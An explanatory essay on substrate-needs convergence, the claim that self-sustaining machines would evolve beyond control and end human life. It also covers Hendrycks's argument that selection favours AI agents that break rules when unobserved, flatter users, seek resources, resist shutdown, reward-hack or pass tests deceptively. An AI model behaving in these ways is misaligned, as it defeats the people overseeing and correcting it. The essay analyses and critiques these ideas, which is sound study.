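# Substrate-Needs Convergence and the Evolutionary Case Against Lasting Control of Self-Sustaining AI

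## The claim, its authors and the ideas it rests on

Substrate-needs convergence is the claim that machines able to run, repair and rebuild themselves without people would eventually make the planet uninhabitable for humans, whatever goals or safeguards the machines began with. On this view, evolutionary selection pushes the parts of any such system toward whatever outside conditions keep those parts in existence, and those conditions differ from the ones human bodies need.

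"Substrate" here means the physical material that makes up a system, which is silicon and metal in a computer and living cells in a person. The claim comes from the philosopher Forrest Landry, and most readers have met it through Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo, who write about AI safety on internet forums such as LessWrong. Unlike most warnings about advanced AI, it applies even to a machine that is neither hostile nor badly instructed. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo (2024) writes that much of the work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that people can live with, assumes that a powerful enough agent will get what it wants if no rival can stop it. If substrate-needs convergence is right, that assumption is false, and a machine that sincerely wanted people to live would still end up killing them.

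### Four terms

The claim covers only self-sufficient machine systems, which maintain, repair and reproduce all their own hardware and code, from the mine to the chip factory, without people. A robot vacuum cleaner that recharges itself at its dock is not self-sufficient, because people still have to replace its battery when it dies, and people work in the lithium mine, cell factory and shipping line that supply the new one. Ellen argues in *The convergent dynamic we missed* that machinery must make its own replacement parts if it is to last, because every physical part wears out.

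The proponents usually call such a system "AGI" or "ASI", which can confuse readers because most people use those terms for AI of broad human or superhuman ability. A brilliant program that runs on rented servers is not self-sufficient, but a fully automated industrial economy would be, even if it were not very intelligent. *Limits to Control*, a LessWrong page that Ellen edits, instead uses the term "fully autonomous AI". Its definition adds that the components keep learning new functions from their environment, which matters because learning is a source of change in the components.

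Selection is the spread of variants that persist or copy themselves more than others. It needs variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, and a mown lawn has all three. Dandelion stems vary in height, seedlings resemble their parents, and the mower cuts the tall plants before they can seed, so the short ones leave more offspring. After some years the dandelions are short, although nobody intended this and the gardener presumably wanted no dandelions at all. If seedlings did not resemble their parents, mowing would not change the average height, however long it continued.

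In a machine system, components would take the place of the plants, and a variant is any changed version of a component. Petillo counts bits flipped by cosmic rays, code the system has learned from its inputs, new arrangements of hardware, and old parts connected in new ways. It is easy to accept that machine parts vary in this sense, but much less obvious that they meet the other two conditions when a single designer controls which of them get copied.

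A control loop is the cycle by which a system keeps its effects within set limits, and its steps are sensing, modelling, simulating, evaluating and acting. In home heating, a thermometer measures the room's temperature. The controller uses a rough model of how fast the house loses heat to predict how warm the room will be by seven o'clock, compares the prediction with the temperature on the dial, and turns the boiler on or leaves it off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper from outside Landry's circle, uses heating to explain a limit on all such loops, the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. A controller can hold its target only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances in its environment. A boiler too small for a blizzard will not keep the room warm, however good the thermostat is. The paper also distinguishes what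 a system can do from what it will do, and counts only the latter toward control. For example, a large boiler on a timer that cuts out at midnight will also fail to keep the room warm in a blizzard.

Ashby's law does not determine whether disturbances exceed responses in a given case. The proponents' central premise, the control inequality, is that they always do for a self-sufficient machine system. The proponents maintain that holding off selection takes more control than any system can have. Two readers who commented on Petillo's post identified this premise as the main crux, and Petillo had already said that proving it was beyond the post's scope.

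Error correction, the last of the terms, means detecting departures from a reference and restoring it. Suppose a family keeps three handwritten copies of a recipe, and one calls for twenty grams of salt where the others have two. Comparing the copies exposes the error, and the majority version is used to correct it. If each copy independently has a one in a hundred chance of an error on a given line (an illustrative figure), two or more copies will be wrong on that line only about three times in ten thousand. More copies reduce that chance further, and engineers use far more efficient schemes. But the comparison protects only the text of the recipe. It cannot show that the dish will make a guest with an allergy ill. Much of the later argument over error correction concerns this difference between keeping a description intact and keeping its consequences harmless.

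### Planned means and unplanned effects

The claim's name echoes an older idea, instrumental convergence, and the two are easy to confuse. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of planners with very different goals to seek the same means. Stephen Omohundro gave an early statement of it in a 2008 paper. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises it, almost any efficient goal-directed system would try to make itself more efficient, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Nobody has to program these drives in. For example, a rational system has a reason to stay on because it can make no progress toward its goal once it is switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised the point in a definition quoted in the legal paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He wrote that some instrumental values help an agent "for a wide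 range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and so a broad spectrum of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

The strength of this tendency is disputed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a decision-theoretic analysis by the philosopher Gallow, who considered agents with randomly selected desires. He found that they are biased toward preserving their desires and toward choices that keep further choices open, though others had expected something closer to a guarantee. He found no bias toward self-preservation, and gave no better than even odds that such an agent acts to promote its own survival.

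Gallow's result does not affect substrate-needs convergence, because the claim does not depend on a planner. Ellen contrasts optimisation inside the system, for explicit goals, with selection from outside it, for implicit needs. A machine that builds more computing hardware to simulate the future more accurately would be a case of instrumental convergence. Ellen illustrates selection from outside with *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that reproduces in cats. It alters an infected rat's brain so that the rat loses its fear of the smell of cats and walks up to one. The cat eats the rat, even though the rat is far more capable than the parasite, and the parasite infects its next host. The parasite has no plan, only an effect on its surroundings that leads to more parasites. Similarly, a "need" in substrate-needs convergence is a condition that a part depends on to continue existing, whether or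 not anything wants it.

In an invented example involving machines, one version of the software for running smelters happens to run them a little hotter, and hotter smelters turn out more of the parts from which the system builds new smelters with the same software. The next year there are more hot smelters, though no component had heat as a goal. If the system's monitoring does not connect the software with the rising temperature, no component will correct it.

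Ellen argues that the parasite analogy is incomplete in a way that makes the conclusion worse. A parasite harms its host, so hosts evolve defences. A machine variant might instead help the machines around it to multiply, leaving little selection pressure on the system as a whole to suppress it. On Ellen's reading, the safeguards that people built in would then slow reproduction, and selection would work against them. This holds only if the safeguards are themselves subject to variation and selection, which opponents deny.

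Giving a machine good goals would remove much of the worry about instrumental convergence but would not, on its own, stop selection. However, selection has no foresight, and a planner might anticipate it and act against it.

### Where the claim came from

Landry made the case in a dialogue called *No People as Pets*, which has a subtitle about the failure of "exogenous", or external, alignment. Roman Yen wrote a summary for lay readers, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*. The argument is largely economic. It holds that silicon-based machines and carbon-based life need separate environments, and that only the machines could maintain a barrier between them. People would have nothing to offer in return, because the machines would have no use for human labour, thought or reproduction. The dialogue's title refers to the conclusion that machines would have no reason to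 keep people even as pets.

Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection under Yen's summary that has shaped the discussion since. She wrote that the argument merely rephrases the ordinary alignment problem. An AI that does not care about people has no reason to protect them, but the question is whether somebody could build one that does. She added that most of the piece concerned an ecosystem of competing machines, which she thought nobody expected to be safe. Landry replied by recasting the argument in terms of energy and materials. He maintained that two agents that draw energy from the world by different processes will diverge in what they value to the same degree, and that no method of control can fully constrain the divergence. He asserted both points without deriving them. Still, his reply is closer to the current claim than the dialogue's economic argument is, because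 it no longer depends on what people could trade.

In March 2023, on the day OpenAI released its paper on GPT-4, Landry recorded an interview with the podcaster Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry considers misalignment guaranteed, whereas the common position is that it is possible or probable. He argued that to keep a system safe, one must know its inputs, model its inner workings, predict its outputs, compare those with a standard of safety, and constrain what it does, and that each of these steps runs into its own limit. Rutt took one such limit, Rice's theorem, to be central to the argument, though Landry called it only one example among several. This computer science result rules out any general procedure that could decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as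 being safe. Because the theorem concerns all programs at once, it does not prevent an engineer from building only programs whose behaviour somebody can check. Yen concedes this in a summary but replies that nobody could confine a self-rewriting machine to those programs, a claim about machines that does not follow from Rice's theorem.

Ellen, who calls Landry a mentor, has repeatedly tried to explain the reasoning in plain language. The most enduring of these attempts, *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, appeared on LessWrong in June 2023, and *The convergent dynamic we missed* is an extract from it. In March 2024, Petillo published a post that laid out the argument in nine steps. It opens a sequence, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, intended for readers who think about AI in terms of the alignment problem. Petillo declined to say whether the argument is true, but reported becoming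 less sceptical after studying it more closely. Ellen checked the summary for accuracy.

Petillo also drew on a recorded conversation with Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A comment under the post mentions three long calls with Sandberg and Linsefors, with an edited transcript of the first. These calls are not evidence that either of them accepted the argument. Linsefors had said that she was not yet convinced the problem was unsolvable, and the talk on theoretical limits to control that Sandberg prepared for a later workshop was subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

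That workshop was held at the University of Louisville in June 2025. By then the group had changed the name of its subject from *Fundamental Controllability Limits* to Limits to Control. Its stated aims are to find limits that hold for any method of controlling such an AI, to describe dynamics that fall outside those limits, and to prove that long-term safety is impossible. Ellen published "Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'" in July 2025, and Petillo published "Principles of AI Uncontrollability", the latest entry on the group's list, in August.

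All of these are forum posts, and none has been peer reviewed. That does not make the argument wrong, but it means that no referee has had to check it line by line. The reading list for the *Limits to Control Workshop* puts everything by Landry, Ellen and Petillo under "essays". Its "papers" section has works by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville, on limits to controlling AI in general, some of them published in journals. The list still describes two other papers as forthcoming, one on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, and one on a logical framework by Richard Everheart. The space for the workshop's proceedings is empty. Ellen and Petillo are largely relaying Landry's reasoning, so their agreement with him adds little independent support.

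### Plausible, likely, inevitable

Petillo separates three claims one might make about the argument: that it is plausible, that it is likely, and that it has been proven. Each needs a different kind of support, and much of the dispute comes from people defending one claim while their critics attack another.

The claim is plausible if each step could happen and nothing known rules out the whole, which is all that Petillo's post sets out to show. It is likely if the outcome is more probable than not within a period that people have reason to care about. Showing that it is likely requires estimates of how often dangerous variants arise, how many escape correction and how fast the survivors spread. A conclusion can be unlikely even when every step is plausible. For illustration, if an argument needed five independent premises and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, all five would be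 true only about a third of the time. The claim is inevitable if no design can escape it, however intelligent the designer. Landry and Ellen hold this view, and the introduction to Petillo's sequence accordingly describes a self-sufficient machine system compatible with biological life as "impossible in principle". Only a proof of the control inequality, or something close to one, could establish inevitability. A single sound design that held off selection indefinitely would refute it, but might barely change the likelihood.

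One commenter under Petillo's post found the argument plausible but wanted more before calling it likely. The commenter suspected that the proofs assume infinite time, in which everything possible happens, and that on any shorter timescale the argument requires a superintelligence incompetent enough not to watch for the problem. Petillo replied that the arguments do not rely on infinite time, but accepted the word "incompetent" in a limited sense, because the machine would fail to keep its effects within the bounds of its original values. Petillo held that it would fail only because the task is impossible, however the machine used its resources. This reply is consistent, but it depends entirely on a proof of that impossibility. When another reader asked for a link to a proof, a reply from the proponents' side did not include one. It asked for patience and compared the reasoning to Gödel's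 incompleteness theorems, whose unfamiliar language also took time to absorb.

Writers on these questions hold three main positions. Landry and Ellen hold that hostile conditions are inevitable once a self-sufficient machine system exists, so the only safe course is never to build one. Other writers regard selection among AI systems as a real danger, perhaps the likely outcome if people do nothing, but believe people can resist it. A third group thinks a capable designer can prevent selection, especially if the machines form a singleton, a single decision-making order that no rival can challenge. Ellen traces this confidence in design to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, and his essays on the mathematics of evolution. Ellen thinks these essays contain mistakes that a modern evolutionary biologist could have corrected.

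## The argument that self-sufficient machines must end human life

Critics of substrate-needs convergence reject different parts of it. Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps so that an objector can say which one fails. It gives some steps several paragraphs and others a single line.

### The nine steps

Step 1 is that any system is limited in what it can know and do. Sensors take in a small part of the world and add noise, models leave things out, and the motors and valves through which a machine acts are imprecise. Petillo argues that no amount of intelligence would make it possible to predict all the relevant consequences of one's actions, just as none would make perpetual motion or faster-than-light travel possible.

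Step 2 applies this limit to machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself. Even a superintelligent machine will fail to predict some effects of these changes, and Petillo expects the errors to grow as the machine acts on the whole world and gains interacting parts. The machine also cannot safely ignore effects that look unimportant. As Yen points out in *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, feedback can make a trivial effect serious much later, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

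According to step 3, the surprises will include some newly learned or assembled subsystems that are more growth-oriented than the machine intended, meaning they tend to persist, expand or copy themselves. Most accidental changes harm the part that carries them and disappear. The machine will suppress some of the others, but a few will protect themselves well enough to last. Petillo considers a change in the machine's own values especially disruptive, because the machine might benefit from it and spread it further.

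In step 4, selection favours the growth-oriented subsystems over those that serve the original goals. Petillo regards this as uncontroversial once variation exists, and suggests that anyone who objects may really doubt that growth-oriented subsystems arise or that they survive correction. The more a subsystem is devoted to growth, the better it does, so even a partial tendency is an advantage.

Step 5 is the control inequality, and Petillo calls the gap between the control needed and the control possible a difference in kind. The post offers an intuition about simulation rather than a proof. Gas molecules in a sealed container move chaotically, but their movements average out, so a simple law gives the pressure. Three bodies orbiting one another are easy to simulate, but any small error in their measured positions grows exponentially, and the simulation soon departs from the real orbits.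 Proponents think that a world full of self-modifying machinery would be more like the three bodies than the gas. This comparison is about prediction, though, and control does not always need long-range prediction. Space agencies keep telescopes on unstable orbits for years by making small, regular corrections.

Proponents argue that greater intelligence would not close the gap, because it requires more components, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. Ten components, for example, form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, while twenty form 190 pairs and over a million groups. These counts are upper limits, because engineers deliberately build parts that can affect one another only through a few narrow connections.

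One proponent, replying under Petillo's post, illustrates the inequality with the Boeing Max aircraft that lost a door in flight, even though two earlier crashes had given the company and its regulator every reason to improve their procedures. The proponent accepts that control works for most problems most of the time, but denies that it can work for every problem every time. The proponent adds that unknowns in ordinary engineering shrink as engineers learn, whereas a machine that is learning keeps creating new ones.

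In step 6, the original goals are displaced as goals that serve a subsystem's own needs with maximum efficiency make up a growing share of the total. Petillo expects the new goals to overlay the old ones at first and replace them later. A small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose one component in a million belongs to a variant that leaves 1 per cent more copies than the rest in each round of replacement. If nothing removes the variant, it will make up half the population after about 1,390 rounds.

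Step 7 holds that silicon machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs. As evidence, Petillo cites the lethal temperatures and chemicals used in chipmaking and the environmental damage that has accompanied industry's expansion. On this view, merging people with machines would only move the conflict inside a single body. When Petillo asked whether the argument would apply to bioengineered creatures bred to do the work of advanced AI, the proponents' answer was that it would not, or only to a limited extent. The danger they describe therefore comes from the artificial substrate and would not arise from every self-sustaining intelligence.

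Step 8 is the claim that the machines have a competitive advantage, for which Petillo mostly refers to arguments made elsewhere. Yen argues that nothing in a living ecosystem can eat or decompose a silicon machine, while the machines would have a use for the atoms in living things.

The conclusion, step 9, is that toxic effects accumulate beyond the machine's ability to correct them until all biological life is gone, whatever values the machine began with. Petillo considers the objection that human industry need not destroy nature either. Petillo answers that people have a reason to hold back, because they depend on nature and have seen societies collapse locally after living out of balance with it. A machine on a different substrate would have no such reason arising from its own survival.

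### Why a single AI would be no escape

Petillo describes the machine as a population of components, with more fluid boundaries between them than those between people. Selection could not act on a lone agent with no rivals and no separate parts, but an agent that ran the world's mines, power stations and chip factories would have an enormous number of parts. These parts wear out, and whichever designs and code the system copies more often become more common, even if only one mind is in charge.

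For this reason, the argument does not depend on whether there will be one AI or many, how quickly such systems will arrive, or how hierarchical they will be. Yen maintains that substrate-needs convergence would take over in the long run even with a singleton.

A self-sufficient machine can be compared to the human body, which has one brain but whose cells divide separately. Some of those cells become cancerous, and although the immune system suppresses most of them, a few resist and kill the person. Petillo leaves open whether a machine would be better or worse at suppressing its rogue parts. Its intelligence might make it better at finding them, but it would be larger and more complex than a body, and its growth-oriented parts might make the whole system hardier, which a tumour never does. Petillo treats this as a question about how likely the outcome is, separate from whether it is plausible.

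### Human safeguards as the parasite

Ellen notes that the parasite *Toxoplasma* infects about 30 per cent of people, so a large brain is no defence against a small invader. Ellen then reverses the comparison, because a virus or parasite generally does not copy itself together with its host's DNA, whereas the code and hardware of a self-sufficient machine system spread together.

Ellen argues that people and their safeguards are like parasites, because they hold back the system's growth for their own benefit. Ellen compares the safeguards to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria, and expects selection to remove the safeguards.

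A hypothetical example shows how this could happen without any component resisting human control. A system runs thousands of automated mines, each of which must stop digging when dust near a town exceeds a limit. One mine's sensor reads slightly low, so that mine stops less often and produces more ore. The system copies its most productive mines when it builds new ones, so the faulty sensor design spreads. This depends on new mines inheriting the fault and on the system choosing what to copy by output alone. If the system copied every sensor from a checked master design, or also judged mines by dust readings from independent instruments, the fault would not spread this way.

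### Trade, and control from the inside

Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets* reaches a similar conclusion through economics. In Yen's summary, the argument starts from chemistry. Carbon reactions generally take place between about −100 and 500 degrees Celsius, and silica reactions between 500 and 3,000, so the two kinds of life would need a barrier between them that only the machines could maintain. The barrier would have to hold perfectly forever, because one gap wide enough for a self-copying machine would let it spread through the living world.

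The machines would therefore need a continuing reason to maintain the barrier, and Landry argues that trade would not provide one. He reduces all human exchange to markets for physical labour, intelligence and reproduction. Machines would do physical work with less energy and at temperatures that no person could survive. Their intelligence would come to exceed human intelligence, and they would have no use for human reproduction because they would build their successors in factories. They would then have nothing to buy from people.

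Even if people were worse than machines at every task, both could gain from trade if each concentrated on what it did relatively well, as economists have taught since David Ricardo. Landry's conclusion holds despite this objection only because people need land, water and air to work at all. Suppose that a plot of land feeds one person whose work is worth 1 unit a year to the machines, while the same plot covered with solar panels would power machines whose work is worth 50. The machines would gain more by taking the land than by trading with the person who lives on it. Trade would protect that person only while something enforced their claim to the land, and trade alone cannot provide that enforcement.

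Linsefors objected that none of this rules out alignment by design. Parents feed infants who offer them nothing in exchange, and a machine built to care about people would not need anything in return either. "Exogenous" in the dialogue's subtitle means "from outside", and trade is an outside incentive. To answer her, the proponents have to show that control from the inside also fails.

Yen considers several ways to control the machine from inside. Yen argues that programming it to always maintain the barrier would not work, because a machine that continually rewrites its own code would eventually overwrite or circumvent the instruction. It might also open a hole in the barrier as an unforeseen side effect, and its limited sensors might not detect the hole. Relying on backups to recover when something goes wrong means releasing new code before knowing whether it does harm.

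Landry's own reply to Linsefors relies on levels of abstraction. At a low level, the question is whether a stored bit has kept its value. At a higher level, it is whether a program does what its designers meant, and higher still, whether an entire automated economy leaves people alive. Landry argues that with each level, machine and human interests diverge further and less control is available. He thinks that even the weakest definition of safety, not eventually killing everyone, would require control at a level where it is impossible. Control is plausibly harder at higher levels, but Landry offers no measure of it that would show at what level it fails.

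Yen's answer to another question weakens the case. Asked why a machine could not track the limited number of conditions that keep people alive, such as temperature, Yen replies that it would have no reason to, because people have nothing to offer in trade. That reply is irrelevant if the machine's designers gave it a reason, so the argument about trade is decisive only if built-in control has separately been shown to fail.

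A commenter under Petillo's post suggested that if people can work out that an aligned machine would eventually turn lethal, the machine should be able to work it out too, and would then shut itself down. The commenter compared it to a villager who, bitten by a werewolf, gives up his life before the full moon to save his neighbours. Landry objected that the argument assumes the machine already protects people in a lasting way. Ellen thought the two had different things in mind. Builders might direct a machine toward specified goals in the settings they know, but in Ellen's view no machine could care comprehensively for everything people need wherever they are.

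Petillo responded that the outcome depends on when the machine makes the discovery. In the laboratory, it might only need to persuade its operators to stop. Once it was running worldwide, a shutdown could itself select for the components that were hardest to switch off, because those would be left running.

### If every step is true

Even if each step is true as Petillo words it, extinction does not follow without further assumptions, the first of which concerns the supply of variants. According to step 3, dangerous subsystems will eventually appear. If the machine corrects the first one, or that subsystem fails for some other reason, extinction requires another, and so on for as long as the machine runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a dangerous variant escaping correction is 1 per cent in every century. After 10,000 years, the chance that at least one has escaped is about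 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards 100 per cent. But if the machine learns from its near misses and the risk halves with each century, the total never exceeds 2 per cent, however long the machine runs. Landry expects the process to take less than 500 years, which would require a much higher rate than either of these.

The argument also requires machine and human needs to be incompatible across the whole planet. Step 7 holds inside a blast furnace, where the conditions are lethal, but steelworkers survive a few metres away. For everyone to die, machines would have to alter the air, water or temperature almost everywhere, or take the resources on which people live. A critic of Ellen's *The Control Problem* asked why this outcome was logically necessary, as promised, when the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen replied that the objection assumed robots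 would decide what to build, when the process is mostly unplanned. That corrects the assumption but does not show that the growth would happen on Earth. Unplanned growth also goes where it is easiest, and the proponents need a reason why that would include the places where people live.

Finally, the argument requires growth with no stopping point. Petillo considers the suggestion that machines might leave the last pockets of life alone once consuming them brought little return, and dismisses it as "grasping at straws". Petillo argues that selection acts on every part of the machine all the time, so sceptics must explain why any part of the biosphere would stay off limits. That might be a fair demand if proponents claimed only that extinction is plausible, but those who call it inevitable must show that no part would stay off limits. Selection does not push life into every available space.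 Weeds have had millions of years to spread but have not covered the Antarctic ice, because growing there would use more resources than it yielded. The proponents' better answer is that changes to the air or climate would reach the last pockets first, so machines would not have to. This answer again depends on planet-wide incompatibility.

The argument depends mostly on the control inequality. If a variant leaves a fraction *s* more copies than its rivals in each round, and the system finds and removes a fraction *c* of its copies, the variant's numbers relative to its rivals are multiplied by (1 + *s*)(1 − *c*) each round. If *s* is 1 per cent, removing about 1 per cent per round is enough to stop the variant from spreading. The system therefore needs to remove only a small fraction of a variant it can recognise, unless the variant's advantage is very large. For the inequality to hold, there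 must always be variants for which *c* is close to zero because the system cannot detect what they do. Ellen argues that error correction itself favours such variants, because it removes the visible ones and lets those it misses grow.

In this form, the inequality would account for the endless stream of variants and much of why growth never stops. But it also has to hold for effects that kill people. Step 1 shows only that a machine cannot foresee everything, and many of the things it misses will not matter. A system built to protect people would monitor air, water and people's health directly, and it could notice a decline without knowing which component caused it. The proponents' best answer is that the decline might become visible only when it was too late to reverse, but they would have to show this for at least one lethal effect in every possible design.

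A reader objected that small errors need not compound, and that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates. Petillo replied that this was an objection to step 5, and agreed that if that step is false, the rest of the argument fails. But Petillo doubted that the record of human engineering applies to a self-sufficient machine, because the machine would be shaping events worldwide and would not depend on the living world.

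### The proof that readers asked for

A reader asked under Petillo's post for a link to a proof of step 5 but did not get one. Ellen replied that a proof would have to be valid and match how physical systems behave, and that it would challenge technologists' beliefs about their power to control technology. Ellen saw no point in discussing the formal version until readers understood the overall shape of the argument, and asked them to spend at least a fifth as much time on it as Ellen spent explaining it.

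*Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a later recruitment notice apparently from autumn 2024, is more direct about the state of the proof. It invited volunteers to join a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams work on research proposals. According to the notice, Landry had already formalised his reasoning, but in computer programs and a precise analytic language that other researchers could not easily follow. Nobody had yet proved the claim as a theorem in mathematical notation from empirically sound premises.

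The project was to start from a simplified model that Landry had worked out over five conversations with Sandberg. Sandberg proposed to study families of functions on binary data, graded by their complexity and by their "hashiness", or how much they mix information. A hash function mixes its input so thoroughly that changing one character changes the output unpredictably. Some functions would represent the AI and others the system meant to keep it aligned, and the question would be when the alignment system could still hold the AI to a desired output. Such a theorem would apply to real machines only as far as they behave like hash functions, and a careful designer would try to build ones that do not.

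The project planned to draft at least one paper by the following April, which would have proved only part of the argument. The first result was to be a proof that a machine's internal control is not comprehensive enough to prevent every eventual lethal outcome. This alone would leave open the possibility that an imperfectly controlled machine never kills everyone. The project would then turn to proving the other half, that selection from outside converges on the death of organic life.

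No formal version of the argument seems to have appeared by October 2026. The *Limits to Control Workshop* listed a paper on control limits as forthcoming, but it does not appear to have come out. *Limits to Control*, last edited in July 2025, still includes impossibility theorems among the things researchers are "aiming to discover and verify". Landry and Ellen may have a sound argument that they have not yet managed to translate, but outsiders cannot check it in its present form.

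Proponents often compare lasting safety to perpetual motion. *Designing for perpetual control* opens with a 2024 remark by Yampolskiy, who likens a guarantee that every new version of a self-rewriting system will be as safe as the last to a perpetual motion machine. It then asks what would follow if only a tiny fraction of the ways such a machine could modify itself were safe. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate laws that they have tested independently for well over a century, and nobody has established a comparable law against lasting safety. Even if only a tiny fraction of modifications were safe, that would not prove that safety must fail. Almost every random string of letters is gibberish, but people write sentences without difficulty because they do not choose letters at random. Proponents need to show that a machine choosing its own modifications could not keep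 to the safe ones.

### A permanent limit on what may be built

Petillo presents the argument as adding a requirement to the usual list for safe AI. The usual requirements are that developers can instil goals reliably, know how to select acceptable goals, select goals that suit humanity as a whole, and prevent reckless or malicious developers from replacing safe systems with unsafe ones. The added requirement is that a safe system must remain safe at scale and over the long term. According to substrate-needs convergence, there is no chance of meeting this requirement.

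Petillo writes that the right policy depends on how hard the safety problem is. If safety is easy, governments should leave the market alone. If it is difficult but solvable, they should fund research and perhaps slow development to allow more time. If it is impossible, the right course is to stop progress towards such systems. Landry agreed in the comments, and according to the notice for the hashiness project, proof of impossibility would likewise shift priorities from making such AI safe to restricting its development.

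The restriction would be permanent, because better research could not remove the danger, but it would apply only to self-sufficient machine systems. Petillo's wording is "impossible (or unreasonably difficult)". Unreasonable difficulty would justify stopping even without a proof of impossibility, but not stopping permanently, because the problem may become manageable later. A permanent ban depends on the claim of impossibility, and so on the control inequality.

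## The view that selection among AI systems is a danger but can be resisted

Selection among AI systems could harm people long before any machine system became self-sufficient. Firms already choose which models to copy, adapt and withdraw, and a program on rented servers can displace its rivals without producing its own hardware. Writers who worry about this do not rely on the control inequality. They think people can prevent selection or change which traits it favors, though they disagree about how near the danger is.

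### Competition between firms and states

The best-known version of the argument is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. It starts from the three conditions for selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, which are variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet all three. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so they will use many different agents. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify existing models and reuse their designs and training data. Reproduction will be unequal because users will adopt some systems more than others.

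Selection among AI systems does not require a machine to reproduce itself. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on Chrome's underlying technology, so Chrome's design spread through imitation.

He takes the generality of the argument from the Price equation, a formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations, which contains no reference to genes or bodies:

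Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait that a variant has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures how much the trait changes in copying.

Suppose that half of all AI agents follow strict rules and half follow lax ones, and that in each round firms make 10 copies of every strict agent and 12 of every lax one. The first term raises the lax share from 50 to about 54.5 per cent. If developers also retrain a tenth of the lax copies to follow strict rules, the second term lowers the lax share to about 49.1 per cent. Fines could also reverse the first term by making lax agents less attractive to copy. So although the equation applies to AI whenever Lewontin's conditions hold, it does not determine which traits will spread.

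Hendrycks expects selection to favor AI systems with harmful traits. In his main scenario, companies give their agents goals such as planning a marketing campaign, along with constraints such as "don't break the law". Less responsible companies weaken this to "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent that can break the law when nobody is watching has more options than one that cannot, so it tends to do better and more firms copy it. After agents go months without a mistake, firms also remove human supervisors to save money, and those that refuse lose business.

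He predicts that several other traits will spread in the same way. Agents may look more useful than they are by telling users what they want to hear. They may gather resources and influence, which help with almost any task. They may also become hard to switch off. If a company has one system it can easily remove and another its daily work depends on, it will probably keep the second. This can happen without anyone wanting it or the system planning it.

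Hendrycks calls such traits "selfish", meaning only that they spread a system's information at others' expense. By this definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless is often selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, likewise cites AI managers that lay off thousands of workers in the name of efficiency. The definition makes selfishness easy to predict, but it also covers much ordinary automation, which does not threaten human survival.

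He argues from history that competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The deep-learning systems that replaced such programs perform better but are much harder to understand, and they acquire abilities their developers did not intend. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems seek power, which his conclusion requires.

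Hendrycks also considers whether AI systems might evolve to cooperate with people, as many animals do with one another. Animals help others that can repay them, but people would have little to offer much more capable machines. Animals also help relatives, and AI systems would be more closely related to each other than to us. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but a group of only AI systems might outcompete a mixed one. He allows that advanced AI might discover moral truths, but thinks it would be foolish to rely on this, because the truths might not favour people and the AI might not act on them.

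### Layers of protection

Hendrycks proposes several safeguards together because he expects each to have flaws. The first is to reward AI systems for the right behaviour in training, which is difficult because they find loopholes. Developers trained one program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored more than programs that went around the course. Hendrycks also worries that a powerful AI could pursue one moral theory to an extreme, and suggests that it could simulate a parliament in which delegates for different theories bargain and vote.

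Rewards cannot weed out a system that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software detected an emissions test and changed how the engine ran. Hendrycks therefore also wants safeguards inside the AI, such as an "artificial conscience" (a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions) and tools that let engineers inspect what a network is doing.

Hendrycks also proposes institutions, because well-behaved systems can still produce bad results when they compete. Governments could regulate AI as they regulate aviation. Cooperating AI systems could also form a "Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's image of the state, to restrain any system that tried to seize power. Hendrycks admits that the Leviathan would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, and would be catastrophic if its members colluded against people.

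Hendrycks also accepts that selection would work against some of these safeguards. People might design AI systems that could function only if people were doing well, but he expects that evolutionary pressure might eventually produce systems that get around this requirement. This is close to Ellen's argument that selection would remove human safeguards, but Hendrycks does not conclude that safeguards must fail. He thinks the open question is how intense the pressure will be, and that people can reduce it by reducing competition.

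### Wolves and dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that Hendrycks has overlooked the more basic question of who does the selecting. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have often chosen obedient dogs and killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding, so many breeds are meek. Hendrycks's examples, such as lions that kill their rivals' cubs, come from the wild, where no breeder decides which animals reproduce.

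The two philosophers argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to argue that selection will act on AI, but his prediction that AI will become selfish depends on a narrower kind, blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses the survivors.

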